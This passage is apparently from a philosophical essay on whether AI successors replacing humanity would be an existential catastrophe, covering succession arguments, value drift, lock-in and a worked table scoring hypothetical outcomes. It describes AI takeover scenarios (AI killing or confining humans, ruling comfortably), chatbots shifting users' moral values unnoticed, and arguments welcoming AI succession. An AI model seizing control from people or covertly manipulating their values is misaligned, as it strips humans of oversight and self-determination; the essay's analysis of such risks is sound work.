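Shiller extends his reasoning to animals in a footnote, where he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life, since wild animals suffer so much, and use the resources for artificial beings. Many readers will take this as a sign that an earlier step in the argument is wrong. He invites that response, writing that sceptics can treat the whole paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

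Shiller's weakest assumption, as of 2026, seems to be that keeping human vices such as cruelty out of artificial minds will be comparatively easy. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests otherwise. If developers cannot reliably choose their systems' values, the second premise supports a replacement that someone might carry out in the distant future, not one that might happen by default in the next few years.

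Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argues that AI systems or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave the argument in four steps on Patel's podcast in September 2025: no government or shared view controls what humanity does, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

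None of this shows that succession would be good, and Sutton accepted that some versions would be bad. He welcomes it because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and because he sees designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. Patel replied that kinship tells us very little about whether to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that nobody will be able to prevent it.

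Christiano has taken a more cautious position. In a 2018 essay, which *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If V is the value of the future and extinction is worth nothing, this requires

V(good successor) ≥ 0.9 × V(aligned AI)

Christiano then guessed, very tentatively, that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that we lose by failing to align it. On that estimate, the average unaligned AI falls far short of being a good successor, but he argued that some would still qualify. His example was a civilisation much like ours that we produce by simulating evolution and then give control of the real world. Its members would not be trying to do what we want, but they might deserve the future about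 as much as we do, and we would hope that another civilisation in our position would do the same for us.

Christiano also thought it was a mistake to compare AI systems to children. An AI might be more like a company, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit. Developers could make such a system very good at seeming to deserve sympathy. He therefore distinguished an AI whose welfare matters from one that would do something good with the universe. We might owe the first kind kindness without owing it control of the galaxy. Since handing over control is irreversible, he treated building good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

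### Nobody there to benefit

The successors Shiller imagines can fall in love and write novels, because he assumes that developers will be able to give them any trait that nature gave us. By contrast, Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe a civilisation that could become enormously rich and intelligent without containing anyone conscious.

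Successors could lose what makes their lives valuable without anyone intending it. In an economy of digital workers, firms could copy whichever minds produced the most at the lowest cost and remove any traits that did not add to profit. Play and friendship might disappear early. If the work did not require consciousness either, competition could gradually remove that too while output kept rising. On the impartial welfare view, this would be as bad as an empty planet, but economic statistics would not show a disaster.

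Faggella's case for a worthy successor depends on the successor being conscious. He describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it, and asks whether we should pass the flame on if AI could carry it much further. If AI systems have no experiences, handing the world over to them would end consciousness.

Shiller argues briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. If artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, we could build creatures that behave as we do and whose behavior has similar internal causes. We already attribute experiences to animals on this kind of evidence. The argument is fairly good for detailed copies of human brains but much weaker for AI systems trained on human writing, which could produce human-sounding descriptions of feelings whether or not they had any. Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think we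 can never know whether we have created artificial minds.

*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves. Existing AI systems have nothing like them, although it is unclear whether an AI would need them to be conscious. The essay also argues that successors should be distinct individuals, not parts of one hive mind, and should have art, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would study physics, because it is useful for building things, but might have no use for music.

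*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the assumption that an AI that turned against us would be less likely to be conscious than one that shared our goals. It suggests that people picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser and react to that image. This seems right about consciousness, since whether a system experiences anything probably depends on how it works inside, and a ruthless person can be as conscious as a kind one. Goals matter more to what the AI would do with its power, including whether it would create other minds and how it would treat them.

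Greaves points out that even AI without sentience could go on to create other beings with good lives. From an impartial point of view, she ultimately cares that many such beings exist throughout the long future, and the ruling species doesn't have to be one of them. This is possible, but it gives little comfort unless the AI has some reason to make those lives good. Christiano doubted that an AI with other aims would produce much of value by accident, because nothing would be optimising for it. Such an AI could also produce suffering by accident. If the most efficient way to control a worker mind were something like pain, an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of minds in pain, which on the impartial welfare view would be worse than a future with no sentient beings.

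### Caring about humanity itself

Many people would object to replacement even if they were certain that the successors would be conscious and happy. *why i am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they spread more slowly and total well-being is lower. The essay still considers it worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

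Some who object would accept artificial successors on one condition. On the *human-values view*, a future is good only so far as human values, or values that humans would endorse on reflection, guide it. AI systems that cared about friendship, justice and beauty could satisfy that condition, at least until their values changed. Other philosophers have defended an attachment to humanity itself, and their reasoning can be put like this:

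1. Some things are worth preserving for their own sake, and not only for the amount of good they contain.
2. Humanity is one of them.
3. If something is worth preserving in this way, losing it is a real loss even when something equally good or better takes its place.
4. So replacing humanity would be a real loss, however good the successors' lives were.

The idea is familiar from smaller cases. A parent would not exchange their child for a happier one, and people mourn a dying language even if its last speakers' grandchildren express themselves well in Spanish. The argument depends most on the second premise. Shiller thinks our attachment to our own species is understandable but no more justified than a bias towards our own sex or race.

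Bernard Williams had replied to this comparison with racism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He observed that racists usually feel a need to support their preference with false claims about the other group, such as that its members are less intelligent. But we openly give "she is a human being" as a reason for helping someone, without needing to add that humans are important to the universe. Williams did not think anything could be important to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge. On his account, people therefore cannot take "the point of view of the universe" when they think about AI, as Sutton asks them to.

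Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who come to Earth and conclude that things would go better without us. If they were right by some impartial standard, should we help them remove us? He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

This argument is persuasive about a hostile takeover. It has less force against Shiller, who does not appeal to a cosmic point of view and describes a replacement without opposing sides. Williams also showed that people defend loyalty to humans differently from how they defend racism, but not that the loyalty is justified. Samuel's version in Vox, that value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us", has a similar gap, because the successors will be valuable to themselves if they are conscious.

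Samuel Scheffler's work bears more directly on a gentle ending. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects people in both cases to lose much of their motivation. A long search for a cure for cancer would have little point, and perhaps even reading and music would matter less. He concludes that the value of much of what we do depends on our confidence that others will live after us.

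If he is right, Shiller's third premise is hard to defend, because the end of humanity would greatly harm the people who lived through it, even if everyone had chosen it and nobody was in pain. Shiller answers that the last humans would have the company of their artificial progeny. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that robots with partly human qualities could make our lives more meaningful by continuing human-like lives after we have gone. A physicist might be content to leave an unsolved problem to them, but someone hoping to pass on a family farm or a religion might not, so the harm of a gentle ending probably depends on what people want to hand on.

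In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) because humans can use complex language, respond to moral reasons, and create art and science. The proper response to something with final value is to make sure that it survives. This argument does not depend on how the last generation would feel, and it explains why extinction would be bad without implying that we should create as many happy people as possible. Shiller could reply that artificial beings might have all these abilities. Frick's best answer is that the abilities explain why humanity deserves to survive but do not make it interchangeable with anything else that has them, just as a great painting isn't replaceable by another equally great one.

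Even if Frick is right, his argument supports humanity's survival, not its dominance. Ten million people could live well on Earth while artificial minds used the rest of the galaxy, and Shiller allows for a smaller version of this. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how many humans there should be and how much say they should have. A community that depended on its successors' goodwill, as giant pandas depend on ours, might preserve the species while losing much of what Frick values about it.

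### A 20% chance of replacement

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that successors will replace us completely, leaving no *Homo sapiens*, and ignores every other danger. The probability of literal extinction is then 20%. The forecaster thinks the successors are as likely to be conscious as not and, if they are conscious, puts the chance that their lives are of comparable value to ours at 60%. The chance that comparable value survives replacement is

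0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

If we judge by what actually follows, replacement is an existential catastrophe in the other 70% of cases, so the existential risk is

20% × 0.7 = 14%

If we judge by expected value and treat every case without comparable value as worth nothing, replacement destroys 70% of the future's expected value. The existential risk then depends on α, the fraction of value that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. It is the whole 20% if α is 0.5 and zero if α is 0.9.

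The table shows what would happen if the forecaster learned for certain whether the successors would be conscious, and changed nothing else.

| Chance that successors are conscious | Chance that comparable value survives | Existential risk, judged by outcomes | Judged by expected loss, α = 0.5 | Judged by expected loss, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 14% | 20% | 0% |
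| 100% | 60% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

With α at 0.5, a discovery about consciousness could cut the existential risk from 20% to zero, even though the chance that every human disappears would stay the same. Judging by outcomes gives an answer that changes more gradually, but it still depends on whether the successors are conscious.

Treating the bad cases as worth nothing may also be too generous. The forecaster's original estimate includes a 20% chance that the successors are conscious but do not have lives of comparable value. If those lives were as bad as the good ones are good, the expected value after replacement would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of what it was before. That is a 90% loss, which is right at the stricter threshold.

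All these figures are nearly the same whether the successors murder us or our great-grandchildren decide not to have children, because the calculation compares whole futures, and eight billion deaths are a small part of the total. Someone who agrees with Frick that nothing can make up for the loss of humanity would not need the calculation, and might put the existential risk at 20% in every row.

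## If values drift, has the future been lost?

People could remain numerous, wealthy and in control of AI, and still come to hold values that people today would reject. Suppose that in 2500 there are ten billion healthy people, and no AI system has ever ruled them. They live almost entirely in simulated worlds and don't mind whether the friends they meet there are real. They have edited grief out of their brains, and they think loving your own children more than other people's is a prejudice.

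Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, nothing has gone wrong, because population and output are far above its limits. Under Greaves's formula, the answer depends on V, the value that someone assigns to this future. They could judge that value by what people care about now, by what people would care about after careful reflection, or by the moral truth, if there is one. Hopster calls the space of possible future values vast in *Future value change* (2022), so this version of 2500 is one guess among very many, but it shows how far the three standards can diverge.

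### A priest in 1500 and a reader in 2026

The yardsticks are easier to compare using a change that has already happened. Imagine that a priest in Seville in 1500 could see the city today. He cares above all that people die in the true faith, and he thinks rulers should punish heresy. He learns that very few children die, but also that most people skip mass, couples can divorce, and the law protects heretics.

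This is close to a total loss by the values he holds in 1500. He believes souls last for ever, so no fall in child mortality could make up for the damnation of most of the city.

It is harder to say what the priest would think after reflection. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith considers the similar case of Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional view, Aristotle would have agreed with us if we could have explained to him why slavery is wrong. If he had stopped later generations from abolishing it, he would have been making a mistake by his own standards. The priest might likewise change his mind about burning heretics. But much of his horror comes from a belief about facts, that unbelievers go to hell, and if that belief is true, reflection would not reconcile him to modern Seville.

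If slavery and religious persecution are objectively wrong, then much of the change since 1500 was progress, whatever the priest would think of it. We might also be doing something objectively wrong that would never have occurred to him, such as raising tens of billions of animals in factory farms.

Carlsmith explains that our being glad the priest didn't get his way is a poor test of whether the priest was wrong, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the earlier people would be glad on reflection.

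A reader in 2026 who looks ahead to 2500 is in the priest's position. By her present values, she might think nearly everything worth having has been lost. After reflection, she might decide that grief was only a painful by-product of love, or that people who cannot grieve never really loved anyone. If the moral truth is that only pleasure matters, 2500 could be a great success, but if real relationships matter in themselves, ten billion contented people are missing much of what makes life good.

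Suppose she gives 100 units to a future guided by her present values and 5 units to 2500. The loss is 95%, so the drift counts as an existential catastrophe even with α, the fraction of value that must be lost, at 0.9. Then she concedes a 40% chance that on reflection she would value 2500 at 90 units. Its expected value becomes

(0.4 × 90) + (0.6 × 5) = 39

The loss is now 61%, which is a catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if α is 0.9. She has not changed any of her beliefs about life in 2500.

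### Hanson's case against singling out AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that anyone who fears AI because its values would differ from ours should also fear our descendants. His argument in *ai fear is mostly fear of future* (2023) rests on three assumptions:

1. Culture can change what humans value a great deal.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
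3. Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.

So our descendants will soon have very different values whether or not anyone builds dangerous AI. If values changed fifty times faster than they do today, the change we would otherwise see by 2500 would take less than ten years. A reader in 2026 could then live to meet people whose values she objects to and who have more power than she does.

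Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) disputes an argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he paraphrases it, you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because selection and culture shape our descendants too. By the same reasoning, any changed descendants who became more powerful than us would kill us, and their lives would be worthless.

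This is a good reply to someone whose only complaint about AI is that its values will be different, but it gives that person no reason to worry less. Carlsmith points out that if human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, we have a reason to exert more control over the future, including the human part of it. He also finds a tension in Hanson's position. Hanson denies that reason played much part in past changes in values, which suggests that the ancient Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection. Yet he wants us to learn from their example that we should leave future values alone.

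Hanson's argument is also a weak answer to the fear that AI would kill people who are alive now. He expects developers to design AI systems that fit into human social roles, and the law to restrain those systems as it restrains people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much, since laws might not protect people once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

Human values may also drift within narrower limits than AI values. The priest would still recognise a good deal in modern Seville, where parents dote on their children and people laugh at jokes and hate being in pain. Some of that comes from biology, which AI systems don't share. Hanson sees much less difference between humans and AI, because he thinks culture makes humans quite pliable. The people of 2500 had to edit their brains before they could stop grieving, which suggests a compromise between these views. Biology may limit drift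 only until people have the technology to change it.

Hanson does worry about one kind of drift. In an interview for The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Whether a culture can last is a fourth yardstick, and a cruel culture could meet it.

### What AI might change about drift

Some people reply to Hanson that AI would change values faster than anything else could. He doubts the difference would be large, and asks why clock time should matter when we could measure change against the events the minds involved experience. But clock time matters to anyone whose mind can't speed up. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, a century of their history would pass in about five weeks, which is all the time ordinary people would have to object.

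A better reply is that people might stop taking part in the change. Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) develops a point from his work on gradual disempowerment, that harmful ideologies have tended to disappear along with their followers. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy now. He compares such ideas to viruses, which spread poorly if they kill their hosts too quickly. A virus that lives mainly in another species doesn't face that limit on how deadly it can be to us, and Kulveit fears the same would be true of ideas that spread mainly among AI systems.

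A commenter objected that most of the world's ideas already spread without Xhosa brains, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a culture would become hostile to humans, but Kulveit's examples require only indifference. People might be persuaded to give their resources to AI successors, or to plug themselves into machines that provide constant pleasure. Kulveit has found a real difference between drift with AI and drift without it. Still, the protection that existed before AI was weak, because it removed ideas that killed nearly everyone who held them but allowed slavery to last for thousands of years.

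Another possible reply to Hanson is that AI could make drift irreversible, even if people later understood what they had given up. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. The people of 2500 might similarly recover an interest in real friends if they still had our books and some of them had unedited brains, and that chance would reduce the expected loss. But ordinary cultural change can also be irreversible. Nobody could now restore the outlook of Seville in 1500. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to worry about particular changes, some of which could happen without AI.

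### Reasons, manipulation and selection

Suppose one person gives up meat after reading about how farmers keep pigs. Another gives it up because an app, having learned that this worked, kept showing her upsetting pictures whenever she was lonely. They end up with the same values, but most people would object only to the second change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, argues that values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. Developers would then have a duty to keep AI from causing illegitimate changes and from blocking legitimate ones.

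Philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values illegitimate. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) worry in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that talking to AI can change people's values without their noticing and so alienate them from who they are. Aboodi replies that this is a problem only if the cause is manipulation. A chatbot that has mostly absorbed American values might slowly pass them on to a user in Indonesia without anyone intending it. If Aboodi is right, there may be nothing wrong with this. Buijsman and colleagues think there could be, and they are especially concerned about cultures outside the rich West. Aboodi answers that the concern with authenticity is itself peculiar to Western cultures.

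There is some evidence that chatbots can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated immorality and punishment at three points in time. The chatbot pushed some of them towards stricter judgments and others towards more lenient ones. The changes lasted, and participants may not have been aware of the influence. A shift in some people's ratings is much smaller than a change in a civilisation's values, but the same chatbot can talk to very many people.

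Changes that people don't notice are the hardest to study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in real conversations, sets out criteria for telling when AI has distorted someone's values. The signs include users later saying that they felt "talked into" a moral position or that they resent having let the AI decide. The criteria also require the user to connect the regret to the AI. This requirement is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it would miss manipulation so effective that the person never regretted it, and the contented people of 2500 would show no sign of distortion.

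Values can also get worse when nobody manipulates anyone. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. A moral AI restricts what its user can do, so other people can trust the user to cooperate. Conditional cooperators then cooperate, but selfish people gain a material advantage, and their share of the population grows. In populations that start out mixed, people eventually stop using the moral AI altogether. If people can refuse to deal with one another, the AI can sustain cooperation without this effect, although some outcomes in the model still favour the selfish. A rule against manipulation would not prevent this drift, because it comes from one type of person doing better than another, as Hanson thinks has often happened.

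*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that guarding against bad drift requires a view about which values are better. It suggests that a new value might be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. It might also be an improvement if it settles a conflict between old values, as respect for the other person might explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't. By this test, ending slavery was an improvement if slavery's defenders had ignored the interests of enslaved people. The test is harder to apply to 2500, because people then would say they had corrected the error of caring more about some children than others, and the reader in 2026 doesn't think it was an error.

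### Would other people's values be any better?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could be worthless if the values shaping it left out just one thing we care about. A civilisation that didn't share our dislike of boredom, for instance, might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks whether, by the same reasoning, a future shaped by most other humans' values could be worthless too.

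Whether the future has been lost depends on how people's values differ. Suppose Ann gives 51 points to each unit of resources spent on pleasure and 49 to each unit spent on knowledge, and Ben does the reverse. If Ben controlled the galaxy, he would spend everything on knowledge, and Ann would still get 49/51, or about 96%, of the value she would get from her own plan. Now suppose instead that Ann cares about happiness that somebody feels, and Ben cares about happy behaviour whether or not anybody feels happy. They would agree about nearly every choice they face today, because the people around them who behave happily usually are happy. But if Ben had the galaxy, he might fill it with smiling machines that feel nothing, because they take fewer resources to make, and Ann would value that at zero.

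The second case is an example of *extremal Goodhart*, in which two goals that are compatible in ordinary circumstances conflict when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. Carlsmith gives real examples. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They have a lot in common, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians would seek an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life of pleasant illusions, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future without value.

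Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that most people are "paperclippers" relative to one another, as bad as an AI that only wants paperclips. You could not even trust your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, because he thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. But he also thinks people who expect human values to converge on reflection are relying on a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He cites an objection by Katja Grace, who points out that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet AI systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, an AI that learns values imperfectly may not usually miss a whole dimension of them.

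Carlsmith concludes that much of the worry comes from imagining any single agent with total control, so the balance of power matters as well as values. A world in which many groups share power could survive a lot of drift if some of them still cared about what we care about and were strong enough to protect it. A balance of power between AI systems would be little comfort if none of them valued what we value.

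### Fixing values for good

Values could stop changing instead of drifting. William MacAskill describes how in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition of *global value lock-in* from the paper *AGI and Lock-in*. Lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before a certain time, but afterwards are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set.

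In one of MacAskill's scenarios, a dominant world power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The government gives the AGI authority over police and military robots and stores copies of it in several places. As newer systems learn and change, officials can reload the original to check that its replacements still have the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means.

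Other technologies would remove the usual causes of change. A dictator who could copy his mind would never die, and could fill the government and army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, and a regime would not need to spy on citizens designed to love it. People could also edit their minds so that no evidence would shake their faith. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to agree with their elders, as Max Planck thought science advances when older scientists die. If so, even a free and well-meaning society could end moral progress by designing its children to share its views.

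If the rulers of 1500 had possessed these technologies, the Inquisition might still operate in Seville. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation would include a rich, spacefaring civilisation that persecuted heretics for ever. It could also include one that permanently preserved the values of 2026, if those contain a mistake as serious as the defence of slavery. Someone who judges the future by present values has little reason to object to locking them in, but someone who judges it by moral truth or the values we would hold after reflection has to worry about both drift and lock-in, because our values may need to change but could change for the worse.

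### Why preventing drift can cause lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill supports a "long reflection" like Ord's, perhaps lasting centuries, before humanity does anything irreversible. He doesn't think free competition between cultures would lead to one, because the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the rest. To prevent this, he suggests measures such as international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He calls this the "lock-in paradox", because we would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later.

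Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that any authority strong enough to restrain competition between values could also lock in its own. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities involved, but suppose unregulated competition has a 30% chance of producing values we would reject on reflection, and a world authority would cut that to 10%. If bad drift and bad lock-in are equally harmful and can't both happen, the authority is worth having only if its chance of locking in bad values is below 20%.

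Hanson also doubts that lasting forever would keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely too, but people keep altering it. MacAskill's later idea of reloading the original AGI partly answers this doubt, because it provides an exact copy of the original to consult, which a city can't do with its founders. It works only if whoever controls the system keeps wanting to consult that copy.

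One way to reduce the conflict is to make commitments that expire. Forethought's *better futures* series lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Countries could, for instance, agree not to settle other star systems for fifty years, after which the ban would lapse unless they renewed it. This would delay one irreversible change without deciding the question permanently, although someone would have to make sure the body enforcing the ban gave up its power on time.

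In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) prefers to let values change and to improve the process that changes them. The blogger would eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments, once there was strong evidence that the systems were aligned, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their current views. If there is no moral truth to find, the systems should seek a compromise among the views that people would reach on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog agrees with Hanson that values will shift dramatically anyway, and so does not consider the possibility of alien conclusions a special objection to AI.

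But if such a system reached a conclusion that horrified us, we might be no better than the priest at telling whether it had made moral progress or gone wrong. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the space around us while AI systems pursue the greatest value further away. This would protect much of what most people care about. For anyone who thinks that value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, however, nearly all the value would still depend on whether the AI systems were right.

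## How does the same scenario score under each definition?

We can see how much a definition matters by keeping one person's beliefs about the future fixed and changing only the definition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 63% chance of a good outcome by 2100 and divides the other 37% among eight scenarios. These probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

1. AI kills everyone, and machines that feel nothing remain (4%).
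2. AI permanently keeps 3,000 humans and kills the rest (2%).
3. AI rules. Billions of people live comfortably on Earth, and non-conscious machines take the rest of space (8%).
4. AI kills everyone, and its conscious successors flourish (2%).
5. People voluntarily become a new kind of being that keeps human values (3%).
6. Humans stay in charge and live well, but their values drift beyond what we would endorse (10%).
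7. A human dictatorship uses AI to lock itself in, and most people live badly (5%).
8. A war kills most people, and civilisation recovers (3%).

Each row of the table applies one definition of disaster. A scenario has a number if the definition counts it as a disaster, and the row's numbers add up to the forecaster's probability of disaster. The two value definitions count a scenario if it is worth less than half as much as a good outcome.

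| Definition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal extinction | 4 | – | – | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 9% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 11% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 11% |
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | – | 5? | – | 19% (24% with scenario 7) |
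| End of intelligent, sentient life | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4% |
| Most value lost, impartial welfare view | 4 | 2 | 8 | – | – | – | 5 | – | 19% |
| Most value lost, human-values view | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | – | 10 | 5 | – | 31% |
| More than 10% of people killed within five years | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | – | – | – | 3 | 11% |

The totals range from 4% to 31%, although the forecaster's beliefs about the future are the same in every row. Even the three meanings of "doom" that Scribner found in use (extinction, collapse and loss of control) give 9%, 11% and 19%.

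Only scenario 1, in which AI kills everyone and nothing sentient remains, counts under all eight definitions. Several of the other entries are disputable, and changing one can change a total as much as switching definitions does.

### The voluntary change

In scenario 5, nobody dies, everyone agrees to the change, and human values survive it. It still counts as a disaster in four rows because no *Homo sapiens* would be left. Most people who estimate extinction risk presumably don't mean to include such outcomes, but a forecaster who applies the literal definition has to include them.

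Some definitions account for voluntary transformation. In the Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt's exception for voluntary uploading also covers people who make an informed decision to turn themselves into very inhuman beings, or even to cease existing. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, a play-money prediction market about AI, instead defines "humanity" to include any non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily turned into.

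Either rule removes scenario 5 from the table if the new beings are non-biological. Literal extinction then falls from 9% to 6%, the 5,000 threshold and collapse each fall from 11% to 8%, and disempowerment falls from 19% to 16%. The rules would give different answers if everyone freely chose to stop having children and left no successors. Greenblatt would not call that extinction, but under the market's wording, nobody would be left to count as humanity.

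Scenario 5 also requires all eight billion people to take part, which would be hard to achieve. If 10,000 refused, there would be no literal extinction and the population would stay above 5,000. But there would be fewer than a million *Homo sapiens*, and if that lasted for a million years, it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's population condition for unrecoverable collapse, even if the new beings were rich, happy and on good terms with the 10,000. Whoever set the question would have to specify in advance whether the new beings count toward the population.

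A question can also exclude the change by specifying a cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers only a fall caused by AI. If people in scenario 5 transformed themselves through genetic engineering without any help from AI, the forecaster would answer 8%, the combined probability of scenarios 1, 2 and 4.

### The 3,000 survivors

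For this forecaster, literal extinction and the 5,000 threshold differ only by the 2% chance that AI keeps 3,000 people. If it kept 6,000 instead, the threshold total would fall to 9%, but the collapse total would stay at 11% because 6,000 is far below a million.

Greenblatt thinks an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans, because it could house people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and keeping them only as uploads might use even fewer resources, something like a trillionth of what the AI would eventually have. If the AI in scenario 2 kept 3,000 uploads and no bodies, there would be no living *Homo sapiens*, and the probability of literal extinction would rise from 9% to 11%.

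Under Greenblatt's own definition, an upload counts as a death only if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. Whether 3,000 uploads are survivors or an extinct species would then depend partly on how they felt about being uploaded.

Sienicki and Sienicki list preservation, along with intervention, biological survival and adaptation, among the possibilities that an argument for extinction has to rule out. Preservation needs separate treatment because people in Scenario 2 are not extinct, even though they failed to stop the AI and could not have survived it by their own efforts.

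### A comfortable life under AI

Scenario 3 adds 8 percentage points to each row that counts it, more than the other three AI scenarios combined add to the literal extinction row. It is also much harder to classify than the others.

The disempowerment definition comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers that included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The people in scenario 3 have permanently lost control, but they are comfortable, and many of them would deny that their situation is nearly as severe as being dead. The wording allows a respondent who agrees with them to leave scenario 3 out and answer 11%, and one who thinks mainly about lost control of the future to include it and answer 19%.

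For the value definitions, *No easy eutopia* offers a precise test. It counts the best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. If we treat the good outcomes as close to the best achievable, we can ask whether a coin toss between a good outcome and extinction would be better than scenario 3 for certain.

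Suppose a good outcome would eventually contain a trillion people spread across many planets, and scenario 3 contains ten billion, whose lives are just as good and just as long. For anyone who judges outcomes by adding up well-being, scenario 3 keeps only 1% of the value, so they will prefer the coin toss. They would even prefer a 2% chance of the good outcome and a 98% chance of extinction.

Most people would probably refuse to toss that coin. If they refuse because they think billions of comfortable lives on Earth already contain at least half of what is worth having, scenario 3 should come out of the value rows. The total then falls from 19% to 11% on the impartial welfare view, and from 31% to 23% on the human-values view. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because people may also feel they have no right to gamble with everyone's lives. *No easy eutopia* also allows that some reasonable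 moral views don't permit comparisons of this kind.

William MacAskill would count scenario 3 as a failure to survive, even though billions of people are still alive in it. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. He defines failing to survive as anything that soon locks us into a future of almost no value, including a case where valueless superintelligence takes power from people without killing them all. He thinks people often use "existential catastrophe" in this way.

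Scenario 3 would again not count as an existential catastrophe if "potential" meant the best future still open, a reading Greaves rejects, because the AI systems could hand the galaxy back to humans if they wanted. Carlsmith compares this to his being able to jump out of a window, even though he won't.

### Whose disempowerment?

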